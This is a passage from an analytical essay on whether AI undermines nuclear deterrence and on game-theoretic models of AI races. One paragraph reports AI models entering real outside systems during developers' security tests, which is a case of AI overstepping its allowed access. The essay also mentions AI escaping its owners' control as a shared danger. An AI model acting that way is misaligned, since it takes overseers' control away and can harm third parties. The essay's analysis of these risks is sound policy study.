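The targets also move, sometimes into areas the searcher has just checked. In the standard formula for a random search, the chance of finding a submarine is 1 − e⁻ⁿ, where n is the time spent searching divided by the time needed to cover the area once. If one pass takes a week, the chance is 63 per cent after a week and 95 per cent after three, and it never reaches 100.

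In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) adds that underwater drones have little electrical power and that communicating under water is difficult. Deploying enough sensors to watch even one country's submarines would require better batteries and smaller electronics as well as better AI. Stefanick knows of no evidence that satellite radar can reliably find submarines that stay deep and move slowly.

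Geography makes some fleets safer than others. American submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. Russia and China keep theirs closer to home, in waters that they defend with aircraft, ships and attack submarines. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. But it was never good enough for a first strike that would have left the Soviet Union unable to retaliate. Stefanick expects new sensors to help the country protecting its submarines more than the country hunting them, because a navy can install and maintain sensors more easily near its own coast than near an enemy's. He concludes that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for at least 20 years.

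A forecast in years depends on the pace of science. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a scenario in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast by 2030, so that the following decade brings a century of progress. The United States plans to build 12 Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one went on its first patrol, sensing would be 50 years beyond the level once expected at the end of that submarine's service life. The paper offers this as an illustration and does not predict when AI will reach any particular level.

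At that pace, 20 years of research would take two. But Stefanick's conclusion also rests on noise, distance and false alarms, which faster research might reduce but could not eliminate. A navy would still have to build the new sensors and deploy them across an ocean, and the submarine's owner could use AI to design countermeasures. The scenario does not strongly support the claim that anyone will be able to find every submarine, but it is a good reason not to rely on submarines alone and to design them for quick upgrades.

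### Mobile missiles

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks, which they hide in tunnels, under bridges and beneath netting. These trucks are a more promising target for AI. American satellites and aircraft probably already collect more data than human analysts can examine, and software could learn to recognise the trucks from photographs, including those of military parades. Narrowing the search area would also reduce the number of warheads an attacker needed.

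The attacker would then have to hit each truck before it moved away. If a truck can travel at 40 kilometres an hour and a missile arrives 30 minutes after the last sighting, the truck could be anywhere within 20 kilometres, an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. Cutting the delay to 10 minutes would shrink the area to about 140 square kilometres, and a truck that kept to roads would have fewer places to be within it. Faster weapons and continuous tracking therefore matter as much as recognition. Horowitz doubts that an attacker could track and strike every truck across a large country at once while the defender was trying to hide them.

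Most of the countermeasures are simple. A state can cover more roads with netting, build dummy trucks, move at night or under cloud, and drive faster. In a war it could also attack the satellites. None of this requires AI as good as the attacker's, so a state can fall well behind in AI and still make a disarming strike very risky.

### Command systems

An attacker might try to block the order to use nuclear weapons rather than attack the weapons themselves. The American nuclear command network has more than 150 systems, including warning satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. Winter-Levy thinks a cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to weaken retaliation, and also the hardest to assess. The UK AI Security Institute's tests offer only limited support for calling it the most plausible, because the AI models broke into a simulated company network that nobody was defending.

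Governments protect nuclear networks more heavily than almost any others, use several systems with different software, and keep some equipment that is not digital. Some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. The AI models in the British test could make mistakes for hours without consequence, but an intruder in a nuclear network might have to stay hidden for months, and its discovery could look like the start of a war. The attacker could practise only on a copy of the network, which would be only as accurate as the attacker's intelligence about the real one.

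Even a completely successful cyberattack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a semi-automatic system called Perimeter that could pass on authority to launch if its leaders were dead, and Russia reportedly still has it. The attack might be more useful for delaying retaliation while other forces hunted for the weapons.

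Amodei's other two examples raise similar problems for an attacker. Hacking the warning satellites would matter most for missiles in silos, which a government might want to launch before enemy warheads arrived. Submarines at sea don't need the warning because they can wait. Suddenly losing the satellites might also convince the victim that an attack had begun.

To influence nuclear crews, AI would have to reach many separate people at once, unless it reached the leader whose orders they follow. AI could also imitate that leader. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes the possibility of fake video or audio of people in the nuclear chain of command. Codes and other checks can guard against false orders, but they can't stop a leader from believing false information. The United States screens the people who handle its nuclear weapons for reliability,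 and Ankit Panda argues in an essay for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that this screening will have to expand as AI enters nuclear command systems. He notes reports of people whose behaviour changed after they interacted with AI.

### Missile defence

Good missile defences would make an imperfect first strike less dangerous for the attacker. They would have to track perhaps hundreds of missiles travelling at 20 times the speed of sound, and hit them within half an hour. AI could predict the missiles' paths and help to tell real warheads from decoys. But the other side can hide what its decoys look like, or stage misleading tests to corrupt the data the software learns from. It can also use weapons that avoid the defences, such as Poseidon, Russia's long-range nuclear torpedo.

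Cost has been the main obstacle to missile defence. Winter-Levy mentions an American system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Pimpale argues that AI could change this by the mid-2030s, because much of the cost of rockets and satellites is the work of engineers and office staff. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. If AI cut the cost of the interceptor to $100,000 while the lagging state's missiles stayed at $1 million, defence would become cheaper than attack.

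That example requires costs to fall a hundredfold, but Pimpale predicts a tenfold fall, which would only make the two costs equal. Even a tenfold cut looks hard, judging by his figures for two rocket companies. Research and administration make up roughly half to 70 per cent of their spending. If AI did all that work for nothing, costs would fall to between a third and a half of their present level. To reach a tenth, AI would also have to remove about 70 to 80 per cent of the remaining costs, which include materials and factory work. Pimpale expects savings there too, and larger ones in defence, where paperwork and security rules add to the price. AI could plausibly cut costs, but the advantage might be much smaller than he suggests, and the other side could respond with cheap decoys.

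### Hiding and finding

AI can also make weapons harder to find. Underwater drones could imitate the sound of a missile submarine, and software could insert false images into an enemy's satellite data. Suppose a country with 10 submarines sends out 40 drones that sound like them. An attacker that can strike only 20 targets would hit four submarines on average and leave six. To destroy all 10, the attacker would have to learn to tell the submarines from the drones or build enough weapons to strike all 50 targets.

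The contest between hiders and finders could therefore speed up without either side winning for long, but each side would be in danger while it was catching up. Suppose an attacker needs two years to turn a discovery into a working system, while its rival notices after one year and needs three more to respond. The rival will be exposed for two years. It would probably notice new satellites or sea-floor sensors, but it might not notice that an enemy had started using better software on data the enemy already collected. If AI progress became very fast, an attacker could have more than enough time to exploit such a gap. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that this could change their conclusion, although they expect armed forces to adopt new methods more slowly than laboratories invent them.

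Uncertainty about who is ahead can restrain an attacker, because a leader who suspects that some targets are fake has less reason to strike. But the defender doesn't know whether its deception has worked. A moderate suspicion that a first strike would succeed is enough to make it afraid, even when the attacker lacks the near certainty needed to launch one. Shanahan warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI able to locate submarines reliably could erode a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate.

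A frightened government may build more warheads, give local commanders authority to launch, or plan to fire as soon as its sensors indicate an attack. It may also hand more decisions to machines. Austin Long, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, explains that the Soviet Union built Perimeter because its leaders had no clear successors and did not trust the military enough to delegate. Horowitz expects the same pattern with AI, in which the states least sure of surviving a first strike take the greatest risks with automation.

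The risks include false warnings. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be an error. An AI warning system would have to learn mostly from simulated attacks, and its operators might trust it too much to question a warning as Petrov did. Long is less worried about warning systems, which already rely heavily on automation. He thinks AI would add only a modest risk of false alarms and could combine more kinds of evidence faster. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, argues that the speed and opacity of AI undermine the caution that deterrence theory expects from leaders who fear mutual destruction. Several nuclear powers have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls these promises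 necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on definitions or means of enforcement.

AI could therefore make nuclear war more likely without enabling a successful first strike. A state that raced ahead in AI to make itself safer might face a rival that kept its missiles ready to launch at a few minutes' notice.

### Acts too small for a nuclear response

Nuclear weapons have never deterred every hostile act. They did not stop the theft of American military files in Titan Rain or the Russian intrusion into the Democratic Party's servers in 2016. As an article in War on the Rocks points out, carrying out a nuclear threat against a rival that can strike back would be irrational. The threat is therefore believable only when the attacked state has almost as much to lose by not retaliating.

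Superior AI could let a state do a great deal of harm while staying below the level that would justify a nuclear response. Suppose each cyberattack or theft does the victim 2 units of harm and a nuclear war would do it 1,000. No single act would justify a nuclear response, but 50 of them would do 100 units of harm. The attacker can also stop, wait, and blame someone else.

Winter-Levy replies that states have a very poor record of coercing nuclear powers with sanctions, cyberattacks and propaganda. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic strength, yet they cannot make it give up what it values most. This is good evidence that a nuclear state can refuse an open demand, but weaker evidence that it can prevent losses that involve no demand, such as stolen technology, allies who drift away, or citizens who gradually come to trust a foreign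 source of information more than their own government. North Korea is also unusually closed, which gives it a protection from outside influence that a democracy could not copy.

Amodei's fear of conquest through propaganda goes much further, and he doesn't explain how it would work against a country that noticed and resisted. A government could expose or restrict a foreign influence campaign, or retaliate by other means, well before it lost control. The more realistic danger is that the government would recognise the problem late and be divided over how to respond.

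Drone swarms fall between these cases. Amodei suggests that an attacker might use one to conquer a country, betting that the victim would not respond with nuclear weapons. But an invasion provides a clear moment to respond, and a nuclear power about to be conquered would have little left to lose. The bet would be much safer against an ally of a nuclear power, such as one of America's allies in Asia, because a president might doubt that the ally was worth the risk of nuclear war. Berlin posed the same problem in the Cold War.

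### Where matching would help

The need to match a rival's AI varies with the danger and with the state's own forces.

| Danger | Protection from nuclear weapons | What comparable AI would add |
|---|---|---|
| Invasion of a major nuclear power | Strong while its forces can survive | Little |
| A disarming first strike | Strong if the attacker expects some weapons to survive | Better protection of command networks, and better decoys |
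| Invasion of an ally without nuclear weapons | Doubtful | Stronger conventional defences, especially against drones |
| Cyberattack and theft | Weak | Better defence of networks |
| Propaganda and loss of influence | Almost none | Faster detection of campaigns, but no cure for distrust |

A large nuclear power's first priority is to protect the weapons it has. Lalwani recommends that governments search their nuclear systems for flaws that advanced AI could exploit, and bring AI specialists into nuclear planning. Amodei also wants democracies to strengthen their nuclear forces, but warns that nobody knows which defences would work against powerful AI. This uncertainty is a reason for a state to keep AI good enough to test those defences, but it doesn't show that the state must have the best AI, since many ways of hiding weapons are cheap and an attacker must succeed almost completely.

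A small nuclear force is easier to destroy completely. In the earlier example, a country with only one submarine at sea would lose it 95 per cent of the time, while a country with 10 would lose them all 60 per cent of the time. A second submarine would cut the first country's chance of losing everything to about 90 per cent. That, or a different type of nuclear force, might help it more than a better AI model would. A state with neither nuclear weapons nor a dependable ally has the strongest reason to keep up in AI, because it would have to defeat an AI-enabled attack by conventional means.

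Pimpale's argument suggests that hiding and hardening would eventually fail even for the large powers if a rival's AI made satellites and interceptors so cheap that no affordable number of new missiles could keep pace. The lagging state would then have to close the gap in AI, sabotage its rival's projects, or negotiate limits. Pimpale doubts that the leader would accept limits, because they would seem to benefit only its rival. But the leader would also be safer if its rival did not feel driven to launch on warning. It could start reducing that pressure by leaving the rival's submarines alone. Stefanick cites a study of China's nuclear strategy that suggests limiting operations against Chinese missile submarines in a conventional war, so that Beijing does not mistake those operations for the start of a nuclear war.

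## Whether shared danger slows a race

In mutual assured destruction, each side holds back because an attacker would suffer along with its victim. A dangerous pathogen or AI system can harm its owner even if no enemy retaliates, because it can leak, fall into the wrong hands or escape control. This shared danger may not restrain rivals in the same way, so it may not remove the need to match them. A country that refrains from building a dangerous AI system can still suffer if its rival's system fails, whereas a nuclear power normally stays safe by not attacking. An accident can also happen to a state that only possesses the weapon, while nuclear retaliation follows an attack.

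### The danger of having the weapon

Anthrax that escaped from a Soviet weapons plant at Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed more than 60 people, all in the Soviet Union. The anthrax letters of 2001, which the FBI attributed to the Fort Detrick scientist Bruce Ivins, killed five people in the United States. Better equipment can prevent leaks but does little to stop a trusted employee from deliberately releasing a pathogen.

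An AI system may itself do things its owner did not intend. In 2026 Anthropic, Google and Meta each confirmed that AI models had entered real outside systems during security tests. These incidents did far less harm than the anthrax cases, but they show that a developer can lose control of a model even during the developer's own tests.

Matching adds to such risks. Suppose, using invented rates, that a weapons programme has a 2 per cent chance of a serious accident each year. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one accident is 33 per cent (1 − 0.98²⁰). If a rival starts a second, independent programme with the same risk, the chance of an accident in at least one of them rises to 55 per cent. If the second country hurries to catch up and runs a 4 per cent risk each year, the chance rises to 70 per cent. A government deciding whether to match a rival should count this added risk against matching,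 even if it expects deterrence to work.

### Why a shared catastrophe may not deter

A large enough danger might still be expected to make both sides stop. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not, and begins with a nuclear standoff for comparison. A first strike costs I to carry out. With probability π it disarms the rival and wins a prize, and otherwise retaliation costs the attacker D. A state that does not strike keeps the peace, which counts as 0. Striking pays only if the prize is worth more than

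(I + (1 − π)D)/π

If π is 0.1, I is 10 and D is 1,000, the prize must be worth more than 9,100. If D doubles to 2,000, the threshold rises to 18,100. More destructive retaliation therefore makes an attack less attractive, which is consistent with deterrence theory.

In Tan's AI race, two states compete to deploy AGI first. Now π is the chance that the system is safe, D is what each state loses in a global catastrophe if it is not, V is the value of the prize, and S is the share of it that goes to the state in second place. The payoffs are

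leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The follower also suffers if the leader fails, so the catastrophe term is the same in both lines and cancels when a state compares them. Leading is better than following whenever V is more than I/((1 − 2S)π), a threshold that doesn't depend on D. With the same numbers as before and nothing for second place, each state deploys once the prize is worth 100, whether D is 1,000 or 2,000. But for deployment to be worth the risk to the leader itself, the prize would have to be worth 9,100 when D is 1,000, or 18,100 when D is 2,000. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", which widens as D increases.

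The danger can even speed up the race if each state trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. Suppose a state thinks its own system has an 11 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 10 per cent chance. If the loss from an unsafe system, D, is 1,000, deploying first reduces the state's expected loss by 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. That covers the cost of deployment, so the state would deploy first even if there were no prize for winning. Tan finds this kind of reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk.

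Tan also predicts that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the rewards. The Soviet biological weapons programme continued for more than a decade after the Sverdlovsk outbreak, which fits this prediction. But the Soviet government hid the cause, so it faced less pressure than a government would after a disaster everyone could see.

### Does waiting lower the risk?

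The nuclear and AI results differ because Tan assumes that waiting has different consequences in each case. Waiting keeps the peace in the nuclear case, but in the AI race, if one state waits, its rival deploys at that same moment instead, with the same chance of disaster. A leader who was certain that enemy missiles were about to launch would also face much of the harm of nuclear war whether they struck first or waited. Schelling feared surprise attack because of this problem.

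Tan's model does give states a reason to wait, because a system becomes safer the longer researchers work on it. But the model compares leader and follower at a single date, so neither gains from the extra research. To see how much this matters, suppose winning adds 1,000 to a state's payoff, second place adds nothing, deployment subtracts 10 and a catastrophe subtracts 1,000 from each state's payoff. A system deployed now has a 50 per cent chance of being safe. If both states wait a year, that chance rises to 90 per cent, and each is equally likely to deploy first.

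A state that deploys now expects 500 − 500 − 10 = −10. If it waits while its rival deploys, it expects −500. If both wait, each expects 0.5 × (900 − 10) − 100 = 345. Waiting is therefore better if the state thinks its rival is at least 58 per cent likely to wait too.

| Cost of a catastrophe to each state | Chance that the rival waits at which waiting becomes better |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 58% |
| 2,000 | 39% |
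| 10,000 | 11% |

Here a greater danger does encourage restraint. But deploying now would be better, however large the catastrophe, if the extra year made the system no safer or if the rival were certain to deploy now. Tan has the second case in mind, because the paper is about a race already under way in which each side expects the other to keep going.

Monitoring can change that expectation. Tan accepts that if the leading state can see that its rival is years from deployment, it has time to weigh the danger properly. Near the end of the race, though, the slower state could learn from the same monitoring that it is about to lose, and might deploy an unsafe system first.

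### What second place is worth

Tan also assumes that the loser gets almost nothing. If second place brought 40 per cent of the prize instead, the threshold for deployment would rise only from 100 to 500, still far below 9,100. The states would wait until deployment was worthwhile for the two of them together only if second place brought at least 49.7 per cent, almost an equal share.

Tan therefore proposes a treaty to share the gains, along with large deposits that developers would lose if they deployed a system without a safety certificate. The model requires a deposit of twice D, which Tan admits nobody could pay if D were the cost of global ruin. Smaller deposits might restrain companies, but no higher authority exists to collect them from the United States and China.

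Competition for the prize may still be the main reason for haste. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. The companies take 18 months if they race and 69 months under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff. In the main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent if they race and about 4 per cent under the rule.

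In Gan's model, companies hurry because each wants to win the prize and each bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. Removing the contest first closes more than 90 per cent of the gap in catastrophe risk, or 69 per cent in a milder scenario where the risk at full speed is 25 per cent. The contest's share is smaller if the other cause is removed first. Averaged over the two orders, it is 65 per cent in the first scenario and 44 per cent in the milder one. But Gan set the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at the assumed speed, so these figures are weak evidence about what drives real companies.

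A state might also gain less from winning than Tan assumes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that even if the first AGI is safe, a later, more powerful system might not be. The winner would then have to use its lead cautiously or face the same risk of catastrophe again.

### When restraint by both sides is stable

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, have each of two states choose between normal and accelerated development. The first to reach AGI receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. A state that develops normally while its rival accelerates has a chance x of being first, which is less than one half. Racing is the better choice whatever the rival does if

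(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, the left-hand side is 24. The table gives one state's expected payoffs when the shared danger is small and when it is large.

| | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 10 | 60 | 74 | 50 | 26 |
| c = 40 | 60 | 44 | 20 | −4 |

When c is 10, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 40, each state prefers to hold back if its rival does, so mutual restraint is stable. But if the rival races, racing is better by 24 in both rows, because the danger exists whether or not the first state joins in, and so cancels out of the comparison, as Tan describes. In both models, a state should race against a rival that is certain to race. Abraham and colleagues are more hopeful because they analyse a choice that both states make before either has committed itself.

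They also consider a race that lasts many rounds, in which both states earn ordinary returns from AI until one of them reaches AGI. Restraint is easier to sustain while AGI seems far away, if careful development earns more in the meantime than racing does. That condition may be hard to meet in an industry whose customers want the newest model.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) similarly describe the race as a trust dilemma. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the AI race and a nuclear standoff are both stag hunts, in which each side does best to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. In its model, mutual restraint is stable once the chance of catastrophe exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm of a catastrophe. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent. A commenter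 points out that a leader who hoped AI would end ageing might value winning very highly, which would raise the threshold.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. The possibility of preemptive strikes makes matters worse. The paper then adds the cumulative risks of misuse, loss of control and proliferation, which could create conditions for cooperation.

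### When one side might slow down alone

In some models, a state may hold back even while its rival races. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interests. In its model, a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on expert surveys. A state that pauses is less likely to win but causes no catastrophe if it wins.

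For two equally capable states, their formulas give the following thresholds. Each is the harm from a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of winning safely.

| | Mutual pause is stable above | A state pauses even if its rival races above |
|---|---|---|
| Second place is worth nothing | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Second place is worth 30% of first | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Second place is worth nothing, but the technology is twice as uncertain | 0.8 | 2.2 |

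The right-hand column has no equivalent in the models of Tan or of Abraham and colleagues. It exists because a state that pauses may still win, and its victory would then be safe. A state that pauses therefore reduces the danger to everyone, including itself.

This "pause" is not much like a moratorium, because even if both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence and wins the prize. In effect, the model compares careful development with reckless development, and it assumes that careful development carries no risk. A real moratorium would deny both states the prize for as long as it lasted, so it would be harder to sustain than these figures suggest.

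A leading state has more reason to pause than one that is behind. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both chose the same policy. If a catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as winning is good, the leader pauses and the other state races to overtake it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) similarly found that participants who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. They also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. The participants had much less at stake than governments do, but the result is a reason not to assume that the state that is behind will copy a cautious leader.

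Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle. How the firms behave depends on the risk:

- At low risk, they race.
- At intermediate risk, they may either race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects of the other.
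- At high risk, all-out racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

The leader can lower the risk alone because only the most advanced system creates danger in this model. The result would be weaker if a less advanced system could also cause a catastrophe. Faster safety research makes restraint easier. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, if safety research advances at half a racing firm's speed, racing stops being stable when the disaster rate exceeds 1 per unit of time. If safety research advances at 90 per cent of the firm's speed, the limit falls to 0.2. But if development is already far beyond what is safe, a leader may keep racing because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about firms but think their results may also apply to the United States and China.

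### How many rivals there are and what they know

Many of these models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In that paper's model, each team has a skill level and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and the less safety it kept, the more likely it is to cause a disaster. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds another team's success. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

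The table shows the chance of disaster with two teams, when skill and risk-taking matter about equally.

| | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity of 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity of 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

With five teams, an enmity of 1 and no information, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent. More competitors usually make the race more dangerous, which is another drawback of matching if it brings a new state into the race.

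In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information increases the danger because teams that know the race is close take more risks. Each team chooses its level of caution once and cannot make it depend on the others' caution. Fudenberg and Koh, by contrast, find that hidden progress makes restraint harder. Their firms can watch each other and respond, so a firm that cheats loses the other's restraint. The longer it can hide its progress, the more it gains before that happens. Monitoring is therefore more useful to states that have agreed on how they will respond to what they see.

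The 2013 model also limits how much danger can restrain anyone, because it assumes that a disaster is never worse than a bitter enemy's victory. Roussel and colleagues drop this assumption, which is one reason they find more room for restraint. The table shows when each model predicts racing or restraint.

| Model | Racing is likely when | Restraint is likely when |
|---|---|---|
| Tan | Each side expects the other to deploy anyway | Monitoring shows that the rival is far behind, or the two sides share the prize almost equally |
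| Abraham and colleagues | The gain from racing alone exceeds the shared danger, or the rival races | The danger exceeds that gain and each side trusts the other to hold back |
| Roussel and colleagues | The rivals are close and think a catastrophe little worse than losing | They think a catastrophe much worse than losing |
| Fudenberg and Koh | The risk is low | The risk is high and safety research is fast |
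| Armstrong and colleagues | The teams are hostile and gain a lot by taking risks | The teams care less about who wins, or skill matters much more than risk-taking |

### What leaders believe about the danger

In all these models, the danger restrains people only if they believe in it. Nuclear weapons had destroyed two cities before any state had to fear nuclear retaliation, but nobody has seen an AI catastrophe on that scale. Even leaders who believe in the danger may accept it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

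Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is growing, and cite opinion polls, expert statements and the government safety institutes that followed the first AI safety summit in 2023. In September 2026 Amodei went further and called for "pacing the frontier", meaning slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. In January he had called substantially slowing powerful AI untenable. Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon supported the call. More than 1,300 computer scientists also signed a letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the established companies from competition.

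These statements fit a coordination problem better than a prisoner's dilemma, because the leaders seem to want a slowdown if others join it. But the statements are easy to make, and they don't oblige any company to slow down first. On 29 September, six AI and chip companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, joined a White House accord on superintelligence that commits them to safety controls and audits. According to Gan, the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race. The audits could still make each system safer. All six signatories are American companies, so the accord gives Washington no assurance about China.

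### Pandemic weapons

Tan suggests that some research on pathogens with pandemic potential has the same structure as the AI race. The shared danger is similar, since a pandemic could spread back to the country that started it. But unlike in the AI race, a state gains little by being first, because a pathogen acts slowly and leaves a victim's nuclear forces intact. If being first were worth 10 and being second 5, and x were again 0.2, the left-hand side of Abraham and colleagues' inequality would be only 1.5, so even a small shared danger would make mutual restraint stable.

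A state may be better off holding back even if its rival does not. Abraham and colleagues count the danger once, however many states race, but each biological programme brings its own risk of a leak or theft. Suppose an accident that spread across borders would do a state 100 units of harm. With the 2 per cent yearly risk used earlier, a rival's programme alone creates an expected harm of 33 units over 20 years, and matching it raises that to 55. The extra deterrence from matching would have to be worth more than 22 units, which seems unlikely for a state that already has secure nuclear forces. A weak state without them might judge differently. A second AI project can add danger too, but the prize for winning may outweigh it.

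Fear of a pandemic is a less reliable restraint on use. The models mostly assume that both sides would lose equally, but a government that had secretly vaccinated its own people, or wrongly believed it could contain an outbreak, would expect to lose much less than its enemy. Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, so an attacker far from the release has little to fear from the disease itself. A group that wanted mass death would not see a pandemic as a loss. The threat of nuclear retaliation could still deter the government, because a vaccine would not protect it from nuclear weapons, but would do little to deter the group.
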